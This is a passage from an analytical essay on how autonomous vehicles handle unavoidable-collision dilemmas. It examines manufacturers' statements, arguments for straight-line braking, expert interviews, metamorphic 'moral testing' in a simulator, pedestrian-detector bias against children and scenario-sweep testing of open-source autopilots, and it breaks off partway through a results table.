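In April 2025, IEEE published a practical guide to applying the assumptions, and in May 2026 an amendment covering more scenarios and types of road user (IEEE, 2026). The working group's eight voting members include NVIDIA, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye. Better assumptions about pedestrians could lead cars to slow down earlier, so that fewer people appear inside the safe distance. But the standard covers what a car should assume about other road users, so a company could adopt all of its assumptions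 without deciding how hard its cars should brake when they cannot avoid hitting someone.

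## What manufacturers say about dilemmas, and what their statements leave open

Mobileye and NVIDIA have published their rules, but most of what outsiders know about other companies' plans for dilemmas comes from interviews, press statements and company reports. Companies usually say that nobody programs the car's choice in a dilemma, that dilemmas almost never happen, that the car just brakes, or that it does not weigh one life against another. All four claims can be true even if nobody has examined how the car responds to a dilemma.

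### Mercedes-Benz in 2016

*Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) reports an interview from the Paris motor show with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. Asked about a choice between the people in a self-driving car and people outside it, von Hugo answered, "Save the one in the car." He said a car could sacrifice itself to spare others, but crashes are complex and nobody knows what happens to those people next, so the car should save the people it can definitely save. He added that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

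Taylor concluded that Mercedes would program its cars to protect their occupants. The quoted remarks don't quite go that far, because von Hugo gave a priority and a reason for it but did not describe any software. *Car and Driver* published almost the same quotations, and other outlets repeated them, including *Fortune*. In the *Fortune* article, *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, Morris (2016) suggested that the policy would make the cars more attractive to buyers.

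Daimler, the parent company, then issued a correction, which Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints in full. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. It said that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, and that its work focused on avoiding dilemmas altogether through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy". It also said that the press had misquoted its manager and left out some of his words. The statement does not include the missing words, and *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had notified it of a mistake.

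It is therefore unclear whether von Hugo departed from company policy or his remarks lost some context in the editing. Knowing which would do little to show what a Mercedes would do, because Daimler's correction does not describe a manoeuvre either. Daimler promised the highest possible level of safety for all road users, but a car cannot provide that in a dilemma, where a swerve that protects a pedestrian may endanger a passenger.

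Daimler had good commercial reasons to be vague. Taylor mentions a study of 1,928 people, published in *Science* that June, in which most participants thought it more ethical for a car to sacrifice its occupants than to crash into pedestrians. But most also said they would only buy a car that put their own safety first. A carmaker that states either priority therefore loses customers or public sympathy. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that manufacturers have little incentive to publicise their principles because any principle is open to compelling criticism. Careful and careless companies would probably issue similar statements, so these statements are poor evidence about the software.

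### Google's answer, and what companies have said since

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, had given a more useful answer in August 2016. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) quotes him as saying that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". He explained that a car can detect what is directly in front of it with more certainty than what is to the side, and can control braking more precisely than a swerve. It would take "a pretty extreme situation" for anything else to be correct. Chatham also said that Google's cars had never faced such a choice, and that if one did, it would usually mean somebody had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier.

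Companies say less about dilemmas in their official documents. Andreia Martinho and colleagues at TU Delft, a Dutch university, examined the business and technical reports of companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. The reports do not address dilemmas that resemble the trolley problem, although some passages hint at concern about extreme situations. The companies accept that their cars will not eliminate accidents. They also seem to favour designs that keep their legal risk low by relying on traffic rules, quick investigations and collision-avoidance software. Companies may study dilemmas without publishing the results, so the research shows only what they disclose.

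Recent statements have added little. In late 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if robotaxis reduced traffic deaths overall. The Independent reports that she thought it would, and that she wanted society to hold companies to a high enough safety standard. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) took her answer as a willingness to pull the lever in the trolley problem. That seems unfair, since the question was about the total number of deaths. But her answer also leaves open what a Waymo car would do in a dilemma.

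David Twohig, a former Waymo director, said in an interview that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not, because they design the car never to get into that situation and never to react too late. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), which describes the interview, reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also rejects the premise of the trolley problem.

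### "We do not program such choices"

This claim describes what engineers intended, but a car can behave differently. In the constructed example, nobody programmed the car to hit the pedestrian, but a comfort limit and a short list of candidates caused it to. Daimler said it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, which could be true even if its cars protected their occupants in nine dilemmas out of ten.

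The same applies to a planner that learns from data. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a system trained without any accident scenarios "will still generate behaviors in such scenarios". They still think it might be right to leave those scenarios out. They imagine two programmers on one team. One wants half the training data to be unavoidable accidents, because it is so important that the car does the right thing in them. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and perhaps get it into accidents more often.

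Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaving out accident scenarios prevents 50 deaths a year in ordinary traffic and causes 3 more in dilemmas. A team that wants to save as many lives as possible should leave the scenarios out, even if the car then occasionally veers into five people to spare one. Basl and Behrends call such an outcome regrettable but consistent with the principle of saving the most lives.

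This is the best defence of not programming the choice, but it works only if the team has some idea of both numbers. The team can estimate the 3 deaths only by running the finished system through simulated dilemmas and recording what it does. The argument is a good reason not to train a car for dilemmas, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of how the car handles them.

### "They almost never happen"

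Freewheeling works through the rarity claim with a mileage estimate that it credits to Samuel Schwartz. People drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a dilemma arises once every 12 billion miles, the yearly number is

12,000,000,000,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 1,000

or nearly three a day. The rate of one per 12 billion miles is an illustration that nobody has measured, but it shows how an event can be extremely rare for each car and still happen regularly. A company whose fleet drives 100 million miles a year would see one case every 120 years at that rate, and could truthfully say that it had never seen one.

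Chatham's remark that Google's cars had never met a dilemma is weak evidence for a similar reason. A standard statistical rule is that if an event has not happened in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. Techdirt gives Google's total only as millions of miles. If it was 3 million, the true rate could have been as high as one dilemma per million miles, or 12 million a year across all the miles driven worldwide. The record was also consistent with 1,000 a year or with none.

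The rarity of dilemmas does affect how engineers should spend their time. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year. If each of the 1,000 dilemmas killed one person, they would account for less than 0.1% of those deaths, so a company is right to put nearly all its effort into preventing ordinary crashes. It could still use a small part of that effort to find out what its cars do in dilemmas.

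Twohig's version, in which the car never reacts too late, is harder to defend. In January 2026 two companies reported collisions that they said their cars could not have prevented. A Zoox robotaxi hit a car door as the driver opened it, and Zoox said that "contact was unavoidable". Six days later a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had "suddenly entered the roadway" and that its car had braked before the impact. Neither account suggests a dilemma, because neither indicates that another manoeuvre would have hurt someone else. But both cars reached a point where they could not avoid a collision, and that situation becomes a dilemma if steering away from one person would mean hitting another.

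In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects to the word "unavoidable". The crash happened at school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out. Waymo's preferred comparison starts only when the child becomes visible, but speed before that moment can matter more than reactions after it. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car with the same reaction time and brakes as in the constructed example. The car would hit the child at about 20 km/h if it had been travelling at 40 km/h, but would stop 2.5 metres short if it had been travelling at 30 km/h.

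Koopman's argument supports what Chatham said about earlier mistakes, and it is a good reason to work on prevention. But it does not show that the last-second response is unimportant, because cars will sometimes make the earlier mistake.

A more philosophical argument that dilemmas are rare is that a trolley case requires two conditions that rarely occur together: the collision must be unavoidable, and the car must still have enough control to affect who is harmed. If the brakes and steering fail, the car lacks that control. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a fast car that works properly, there may be too little room to change the outcome. At lower speeds there may be more than one option, but the harms are unequal, because hitting a wall at 40 km/h will probably injure a belted passenger, while hitting a pedestrian at that speed may kill the pedestrian.

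This is a strong argument against the textbook case in which two certain deaths balance exactly. It does not rule out the lower-speed case, which is also a dilemma situation because each manoeuvre seriously endangers somebody. The unequal harms in that case may make it easier to decide what the car should do, but they do not ensure that the car does it.

How often dilemmas happen also depends on how much danger a situation must involve to count as one. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* quotes Iyad Rahwan, a researcher on the ethics of self-driving cars, who regards the trolley problem as an abstraction for trade-offs that occur all the time. For example, a car that moves left within its lane to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic. Very few of these adjustments injure anyone, so it would be misleading to call them all dilemmas. But every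 car makes them on every trip, and together they may affect more people than emergencies do.

### "The car just brakes"

This is the only one of the four claims that describes a manoeuvre. The philosopher Davnall (2019) defends it most thoroughly, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. She considers a car in good working order that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, with no other vehicles involved, and concludes that it should always brake in a straight line.

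The argument starts from the fact that a tyre can grip the road only up to a maximum, called the limiting friction, and grips less once it slides. Braking and steering share that grip, so a car that steers hard has less left for braking. If braking and steering together need more than the maximum, the car skids. A car that swerves therefore either hits something at a higher speed than if it had only braked, or risks losing control.

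Both outcomes are dangerous. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A car that spins may also take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants poorly. A driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% from the front and 25% from the side, rising to 17% and 85% at 40 mph.

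The car would also need information that it probably cannot get. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so they may miss people standing behind others. They cannot reliably detect how frail someone is, or whether a grass verge hides a ditch. People also move, so if children run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, the children may jump back into its path. Straight-line braking is easier for them to predict, and it is consistent with ordinary road law.

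This is convincing as a default for a car that will hit somebody either way. But Davnall goes further and says that swerving around an object inside the stopping distance is always wildly risky. The constructed example suggests otherwise, because a car that steers gently while braking can miss the pedestrian. If it steers at 3 m/s² and brakes at 6.3 m/s², it has 3 metres to spare, whereas if it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. When the road is dry and the next lane is empty, it is hard to see why the car should brake in a straight line.

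Davnall also limits her conclusion. Braking helps little when a truck is coming head-on. In the middle of a bend, straight-line braking can take the car out of its lane, although she notes that cars should take tight bends slowly anyway. If a loose tarpaulin blows in front of the car while a heavy truck follows too closely, an emergency stop may cause more harm than running over the tarpaulin. She still thinks a general policy of braking is worth considering in these cases, but calls her justification incomplete.

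Even where braking is the right policy, a company has to make sure its cars follow it in every mode. Uber's test car could brake hard, but in an emergency it held off braking for a second and relied on its operator. Cruise's car braked, stopped and then drove on. Some research planners keep following their route at a steady speed when they find no acceptable path. An engineer who knew only the main planner could sincerely say that any of these vehicles just brakes.

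"Brakes" can also mean several things. The example car complies with RSS whether it reaches the pedestrian at 35 km/h or at 54 km/h. For outsiders to be able to check a claim about braking, it would have to include figures, for example that in every mode the car brakes at 7 m/s² or more within 0.3 seconds of detecting a person in its path. It would also have to list the exceptions. Chatham allows for some when he says "almost always", and he places them in extreme situations, which presumably include many of the dilemmas people were asking about.

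### "The car does not weigh lives"

A program that assigns no value to anyone's life can still harm some groups more than others, most simply by detecting them later. If a car detects one kind of pedestrian 0.2 seconds later than another, it starts braking later for them, even if it brakes identically for both after detection. In the constructed example, a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3 raises the impact speed from 35 km/h to 44 km/h. This could matter for children, among other groups.

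Von Hugo's reasoning suggests another way a car could come to favour its passengers. A car has good data on its own passengers, such as how many there are and whether they are wearing seat belts, and its makers have crash-tested the cabin. It has much poorer data on what will happen to a pedestrian. A planner that penalised uncertain outcomes would tend to protect the passengers, although its code would not rank them above anyone else. Daimler's rule against weighing lives would not prohibit this, because the programmers would have weighed only uncertainty.

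Many cost functions rank collisions explicitly. road.cc, a cycling website, reports figures that Google used to demonstrate how its algorithm works, with a risk value of 20,000 for a head-on crash with another car and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. If a planner multiplies such values by probabilities, a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian scores 10,000, the same as a 50% chance of a head-on crash. The planner would therefore accept up to five times the probability of a head-on crash to avoid hitting a pedestrian. This ratio may well be sensible, since car occupants have protection that pedestrians lack. But it still determines how much danger to car occupants the planner will accept to reduce the danger to pedestrians, whether or not anyone calls this weighing lives. Google's figures were illustrative, so they do not show how its cars drove.

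Legal incentives could have a similar effect. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim would have earned. If a company set its cars' level of caution to minimise expected damages, the cars would drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The company could do this using only a map of past claims, without information about any individual.

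Daimler's principle is still worth having because it rules out a planner that looks up a pedestrian's age or occupation and chooses accordingly, which many people fear. But checking the code for forbidden comparisons would miss all of these mechanisms, so the only way to find out whether outcomes differ between groups is to measure them.

### Objections to trolley cases, and what they leave standing

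Critics of trolley cases often seem to be defending the manufacturers, but most of their arguments are about something else. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, starts from how a self-driving car is likely to plan. Her model is the partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical description of how to choose a series of actions without knowing exactly what is going on. The car holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of its surroundings. It acts, receives new sensor data and a reward, and updates the belief. A policy assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected value of

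r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Roff makes the familiar objection that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain, and adds that a car makes many decisions in a row, not just one. Engineers also cannot simply teach a car the right answer to a dilemma. A learning system needs many attempts, and Roff mentions researchers who let a drone crash 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate. Even in a simulator, someone would first have to specify which outcome is right, and philosophers disagree about that.

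Many current planners use methods other than the one Roff describes, but they also choose repeatedly under uncertainty, so her criticism of trolley cases applies to them too. The car still has a dilemma response, because a policy assigns an action to every belief, including the belief that every available path will probably hit someone. Roff warns that a completely new situation may make a car act in ways nobody could foresee. She adds that exact solutions are often too slow to compute, so engineers use approximations, which may not find the best action. Both problems make the response harder to predict, which is a reason to test it.

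Roff would rather ask engineers how they trade one objective against another in the car's value function. The same weights and penalties produced the unintended responses in the constructed example, so she is in effect asking about the rules for ordinary driving.

Other objections are about how useful an answer to a trolley case would be. An answer about a choice between two certain deaths does not settle how to choose between a 30% risk to one person and a 10% risk to three others. A small change to the case, such as making one of the people a child, may reverse the answer. People also disagree deeply about the answers, so a society may need a fair public procedure for setting the rules more than it needs a philosopher's solution. And slightly changing how every car of a model approaches crosswalks could affect far more people than any rule for dilemmas.

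These are good reasons not to collect verdicts on trolley cases and program them into cars. But they concern how people should decide what a car ought to do, and a car will respond in some way before people decide. Davnall instead defends a specific response, braking in a straight line. If she is right, a manufacturer should be able to say and show that its cars do this.

### Interviews with 46 experts

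If the industry had settled on an answer, people who work in it would presumably give similar ones. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, 24 in a Swiss group and 22 in an international one. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, 10 had more general experience in AI, automation or traffic control, and 3 worked for regulators.

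The interviewers described two situations. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can crash into it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed the details, for example by adding people or saying that one of them was pregnant, to see whether the expert would stick to the answer.

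| Response when the details changed | Experts |
|---|---|
| Kept their opinion in both situations | 13 |
| Wavered without committing to a new opinion | 11 |
| Changed their opinion in both | 8 |
| Changed it only in the first (two pedestrians) | 6 |
| Changed it only in the second (boulder) | 2 |
| Gave evasive answers | 6 |

Of the 40 experts who gave usable answers, 27 changed their minds or wavered. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives at stake, and 10 considered obeying the rules of the road most important. Experts who agreed on a manoeuvre could have different reasons for it. One would steer towards a single person and away from a group because a group's movements are harder to predict, not because fewer people would die.

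The counts are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Milford and colleagues recruited people deliberately and through referrals, mostly in Western countries, and the interviewers set out to challenge every answer, which must have produced some of the wavering. Braking could not help in either situation, which ruled out Chatham's answer. Still, it is hard to find an agreed industry position in these responses.

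Some answers that the researchers classed as evasive look more like engineering judgments. One expert said that it might be possible to brake in time, and that steering and braking can be varied continuously. Another would steer away from the closer pedestrian, because that leaves more distance to stop. The second answer is a usable rule and, unlike most opinions in the study, needs only information that a car's sensors already provide.

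## A simulator test that looked for moral preferences

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to measure whom a driving system hits when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. They tested the driving software built into VIRES VTD, a commercial driving simulator. In one scene the car tended to hit a child and spare an adult. In another it hit a pedestrian rather than a boar. Tang and colleagues present both results as violations of moral principles, but neither shows that the car responded to age or species.

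### Testing without a known right answer

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct one. People disagree about the correct output in a dilemma, so Tang and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which changes one feature of the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, 2022) applies the method to simulated drones and recommends it when a test's correct outcome is hard to determine.

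For example, a programmer who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3, because their sines are equal. If the values differ, the program has a fault, although the test does not show which value is wrong. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation.

Relations for cars can come from fairly uncontroversial sources. *AutoMT* (2025), an automated test generator, derives them from traffic rules and makes changes such as adding a pedestrian or a traffic light to a scene. If a tester adds a red light and the car still drives through it, the car has failed, and the tester doesn't need to know exactly how fast it should have been going. Tang and colleagues needed moral rules that were about as hard to dispute.

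### Four principles and their formulas

They drew four principles from the Moral Machine, an online game in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should hit, from Germany's 2017 ethical guidelines, and from two social science theories of human values. They wrote a relation for each principle. In the formulas, s is a scene, π(s) is the path the car drives in it, p(s) is the personal traits of the people in it, and r(s) is everything else about it. The numbers of people in two lanes are l₁ and l₂.

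| Principle | Relation | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Treat individuals equally | If r(s₁) = r(s₂) and p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂), then π(s₁) = π(s₂) | When two scenes differ only in traits such as age or gender, the car drives the same way in both |
| Put human life before animal life | Pr[hits human] < Pr[hits pet] | When both are present, the car is less likely to hit the human |
| Minimise casualties | If l₁ < l₂, then casualties ≤ l₁ | The car causes no more casualties than there are people in the emptier lane |
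| Take traffic conditions into account | If only the people in lane 1 break the rules, then Pr₁[hits human] > Pr₂[hits human] | The car is more likely to hit the rule-breakers |

Only the equal-treatment relation compares two scenes, as the sine example compares two inputs. The others apply to a single scene and specify whom the car should hit, or the most people it may hit. Metamorphic testing was meant to work without right answers like these. Two of these relations also concern probabilities, so a tester would have to run each scene many times to check them.

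The formulas also fail a car that brakes in time and hits neither the human nor the animal, because both probabilities are zero and the test requires one to be less than the other. The same happens with the rule-breakers. Tang and colleagues clearly have unavoidable collisions in mind, but the formulas apply to every scene.

The casualty relation also leaves out how badly people are hurt. In the constructed example, the car could brake and hit two people at 35 km/h, or swerve and hit one at 72 km/h. If everyone the car hits counts as a casualty, a car that brakes fails the test, even though braking may well kill fewer people.

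### How the framework produces new scenes

The framework takes a scene from a pool and changes it in one of four ways. It can alter a person's traits, replace a human with an animal, change how many people stand in each lane, or change whether they are obeying the traffic rules. It then runs the original and changed scenes in the simulator and checks the relations. If a relation fails, the framework saves the scenes as "immoral-revealing test cases"; otherwise, it uses the results to guide the next change.

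Tang and colleagues write the scenes in a scripting language so that software can edit them. Their sample script places a man and a woman about 4 metres apart, with a car about 28 metres from the man and about 27 metres from the woman. The software can change a pedestrian's gender just by replacing the name of a 3D model.

The sample also shows how easily a scene can include an unwanted difference between pedestrians. The man has a value of 1.0 and the woman 0.8 in what appears to be the field for walking speed. If the car hit the woman, the cause could be her slower walk rather than her sex. The original scene alone would not show which, but a tester could find out by also running it with the two models swapped and the speeds left in place.

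### The adult, the child and the boar

In the tests they reported, Tang and colleagues started the simulated car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h, so that it could not stop in time. With the delay and brakes assumed in the constructed example, a car at that speed needs 63 metres to stop, so it can avoid anyone closer than that only by steering.

In one scene, a woman and a girl were on a zebra crossing, the woman directly ahead of the car and the girl in the left lane. Tang and colleagues report a "clear trend" in which the car avoided the woman and was more likely to hit the girl. In the other scene, a pedestrian and a boar were on the crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian.

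Hexagon's product page, *Virtual Test Drive*, describes VTD as a set of tools for building virtual roads, traffic and sensor data to test driving systems. Neither Hexagon nor Tang and colleagues report that anyone gave the built-in driver a ranking of people or animals. Tang and colleagues also do not link the software to any car on the road, so even a solid result would reveal little about real vehicles.

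Several ordinary rules could have produced these collisions. For example, the built-in driver may steer left around whatever is ahead, since cars overtake on the left in countries that drive on the right. It would then hit anyone in the left lane, which is where the girl was. The same rule would explain the other result if the pedestrian was to the left of the boar, but Tang and colleagues do not say where either one was.

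A rule about size could also explain both results. The Mosaic planner's collision score, for example, penalises hitting a small object less than hitting a large one. Seen from above, a girl covers less ground than a woman, and a standing person covers less than a boar. A planner with a score like this might hit the girl and the pedestrian even if it had no information about age or species. This is only a guess about VTD, but the published results fit it as well as they fit a moral preference.

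### Swapping the adult and the child

The tester could narrow down the explanations by running the scene again with the girl ahead and the woman in the left lane, changing nothing else.

| Whom the car hits in the swapped scene | What the two scenes together suggest |
|---|---|
| The woman, in the left lane | The car spares whoever is ahead, so its choice depends on the side |
| The girl, directly ahead | The car spares the woman both times, so something about the person matters |

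The equal-treatment relation requires this comparison. A car that swerves left in both scenes passes, because it drives the same path whoever is there. The published result comes from only one arrangement, so it cannot show that the car broke the relation.

Neither the paper by Tang and colleagues nor its project page, *ads moral testing*, reports a swap or gives the number of runs. The phrase "clear trend" implies more than one run, but the project page describes a single outcome for each scene. The lack of detail is understandable in a short workshop paper that offers these scenes as illustrations of a method, but it means that readers should not cite the results as evidence that driving systems value adults over children.

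The Moral Machine survey dealt with the same problem. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues varied nine factors in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, including whether the car stayed on course or swerved, so they could separate a preference for sparing certain people from a preference for not intervening.

A swap also helps when the results are mixed. Suppose the car hits the girl in 90% of runs when she is on the left and in 10% when she is ahead. The average is 50%, so only the side matters. If the figures were 90% and 40%, the average would be 65%, so both the side and the person would matter. A tester who tried only the original arrangement, with the girl on the left, would get 90% in both cases.

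The number of runs matters if the driver's behaviour is partly random. A driver that chose between the two people at random would hit the girl in all five runs about 3% of the time. If the simulator is deterministic, repeating an identical run adds no information, so the tester should vary the starting positions slightly instead.

Even if the car spared the woman in both arrangements, her age might not be the reason, because she is also taller and wider than the girl. A tester could shrink the woman's model to the girl's size and run both scenes again. If the car then hit the small woman as often as it had hit the girl, size would be the likely cause.

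Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, applied this kind of control to language models, which some researchers use to make driving decisions. They used an AI model to describe photographs of 3,157 street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and removed by hand any mention of the pedestrian's gender. They then added personal details about the pedestrian to each description. Qwen-3, a small open model, decided to stop in 92% of scenes when the description gave no gender, in 61% when the pedestrian was female, and in 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Nothing else in the descriptions changed, so the added details must have caused these differences. For GPT-4o, a much larger model, most differences were not statistically significant.

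These were older models answering written questions, so the percentages do not apply to cars on the road. But the experiment shows that a system can treat people differently without anyone having written a rule for it to do so, and that a careful test can detect this. Yoldas and colleagues had more trouble testing models that take images. They could not find photographs that differed only in the pedestrian, so they compared photographs that also differed in other ways, and they acknowledge that this test is less robust. A simulator largely avoids this problem because a tester can replace one figure and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

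### Why the principles are disputed

Better controls would show what the car does, but whether that counts as a failure would still depend on the principles used to judge it. Two of those principles, minimising casualties and favouring law-abiding pedestrians, are moral positions that some manufacturers and ethicists reject.

For example, a car that follows RSS stays in its lane when five people are ahead and one innocent person is beside it, so it fails the casualty relation. The test would record this disagreement between Mobileye and the testers as a "moral issue".

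Tang and colleagues cite the Moral Machine in support of the casualty principle, since its players strongly favoured sparing more lives. But the players were also 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. The equal-treatment principle overrides that preference, in line with the German guidelines' ban on distinctions by personal features. That may be the right decision, but it means that the list of principles as a whole does not rest on public agreement.

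The German guidelines are also more cautious about casualties than the relation, which requires every car to reduce them. In the guidelines, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. A commission member interviewed in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* recalls much debate on this point, and distinguishes a general policy, adopted before anyone knows who the victims will be, from a decision to kill particular people.

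The principle about traffic conditions changes even more when it becomes a formula. The written principle requires only that cars take those conditions into account, but the formula requires a car to be more likely to hit people who break the rules, even if they are small children.

The evidence for this principle has the same weakness as the simulator test. Tang and colleagues cite a survey question from Liu, Luo and Sheng's *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes* (2024). A girl is crossing on a red light in the car's lane, and an elderly woman is crossing on a green light in the next lane. About 86% of respondents chose to go straight and hit the girl. They may have wanted to protect the person who obeyed the signal, but some may have preferred not to swerve. Liu and colleagues would have had to swap the pedestrians' positions to distinguish between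 these motives.

The Moral Machine provides better evidence because it varied legality and swerving separately. Awad and colleagues found a moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally, but it was weaker in poorer countries and those with weaker institutions. A car that passed this test in one country might therefore offend most people in another.

The principle about animals is the least controversial. The Moral Machine's players strongly agreed with it, and the German guidelines require cars to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. But the relation does not account for the risk of injury to passengers when a car hits a boar at 100 km/h.

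Testers could avoid most of these disputes by using the relations to describe a car's behaviour rather than to grade it. For instance, they could report that a car hits the larger group in 70% of scenes and let readers judge whether that is acceptable. This would be more informative than a count of immoral cases, especially if they ran many scenes.

### How missed detections can put children at greater risk

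Tang and colleagues also mention that driving systems fail to detect children at a rate 20.14% higher than for adults, which could put children at greater risk even if the planner treats everyone alike. The figure comes from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. This is a gap of 20.14 percentage points, and it means the detectors missed children about 1.8 times as often as adults.

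| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The detectors varied widely around the average. Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN missed the fewest people overall, but they missed children about five times as often as adults. The images contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and it persisted when Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults. At night, the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults.

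Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they take up fewer pixels. The people the detectors missed tended to look small, which fits this explanation. But Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so other causes are possible.

The constructed planner shows how a missed detection could lead to the result in VTD. If the software detects both the woman ahead and the girl on the left, both paths involve a collision, and the lane penalty of 50 keeps the car in its lane. If the software misses the girl, it calculates a penalty of only 50 for swerving, against 1,000 for staying, so the car swerves into her even though the planner has no rule about age.

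In the swapped scene, the software would miss the girl directly ahead and the car would hit her. The woman would be safe in both arrangements, so the swap would show that something about the person mattered, but not what. To find the cause, a tester could give the planner everyone's true position and run the scene again. If the difference disappeared, perception would be responsible. Tang and colleagues do not say whether VTD's built-in driver relied on simulated sensors or read positions directly from the simulation. If it read them directly, missed detections cannot explain their result.

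The detectors that Li and colleagues tested are several years old. An earlier study, Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that the 24 best-performing methods all missed children more often than adults. The average difference across all methods was only 0.04, presumably 4 percentage points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the detectors and images.

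There is less evidence on newer detectors. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of YOLOv12 and five pedestrian detectors, but compared poses and hidden body parts rather than ages. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. This could matter when someone steps out from behind a parked car, because the car hides the legs first. Cascade RCNN had the smallest bias in their tests, yet its gap between children and adults in the earlier study was slightly larger than average. A detector that works well across poses may therefore still miss many children.

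*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a system for detecting children on camera and cites recent studies that still find children harder to detect than adults. It also notes that YOLO26, a newer generation of detectors, reportedly improves most on small objects and crowded scenes. The gap may have narrowed if children's small size is the main cause, but neither paper gives a new figure to replace 20.14.

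The older figure also does not apply directly to a robotaxi. Li and colleagues scored single camera images, while a robotaxi usually combines cameras with lidar and radar and checks its surroundings many times a second. A car that misses a child in one image may detect the child in the next, although it could miss a small, distant child in many images in a row. A more useful test would move a child-sized and an adult-sized dummy along the same path and record how far away the car was when it first detected each. At 20 m/s, a car that detected the child 4 metres later would have 0.2 seconds less to brake.

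## Measuring the response across many emergencies

Two scenes on a zebra crossing are too few to show how VTD's built-in driver responds to emergencies in general. A tester needs to run a scenario sweep, which consists of hundreds or thousands of scenes that differ in small, controlled steps, and record the outcome of each scene. Researchers have run large sweeps on open-source driving systems and found failures that a handful of scenes would have missed.

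### Four open autopilots

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, Autoware and the Carla and LGSVL simulators' own autopilots. Each autopilot had to merge from a side road, change lanes, cross a main road at a yield sign and cross at a traffic light. The researchers varied the test car's starting speed, its distance from a vehicle approaching from the side or behind, and its distance from a vehicle further along its route. The distances ran from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40. Where the outcome changed between two neighbouring distances, the researchers also tested distances in between.

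Defects appeared in 3,962 of 14,506 cases, or 27%. These included software failures, broken traffic rules and 1,405 collisions. The 27% is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the extra tests were concentrated at the most difficult distances.

| Autopilot | Test car hit the approaching vehicle | Approaching vehicle hit the test car |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 | 15 |
| Autoware | 12 | 172 |
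| Carla | 166 | 229 |
| LGSVL | 271 | 532 |

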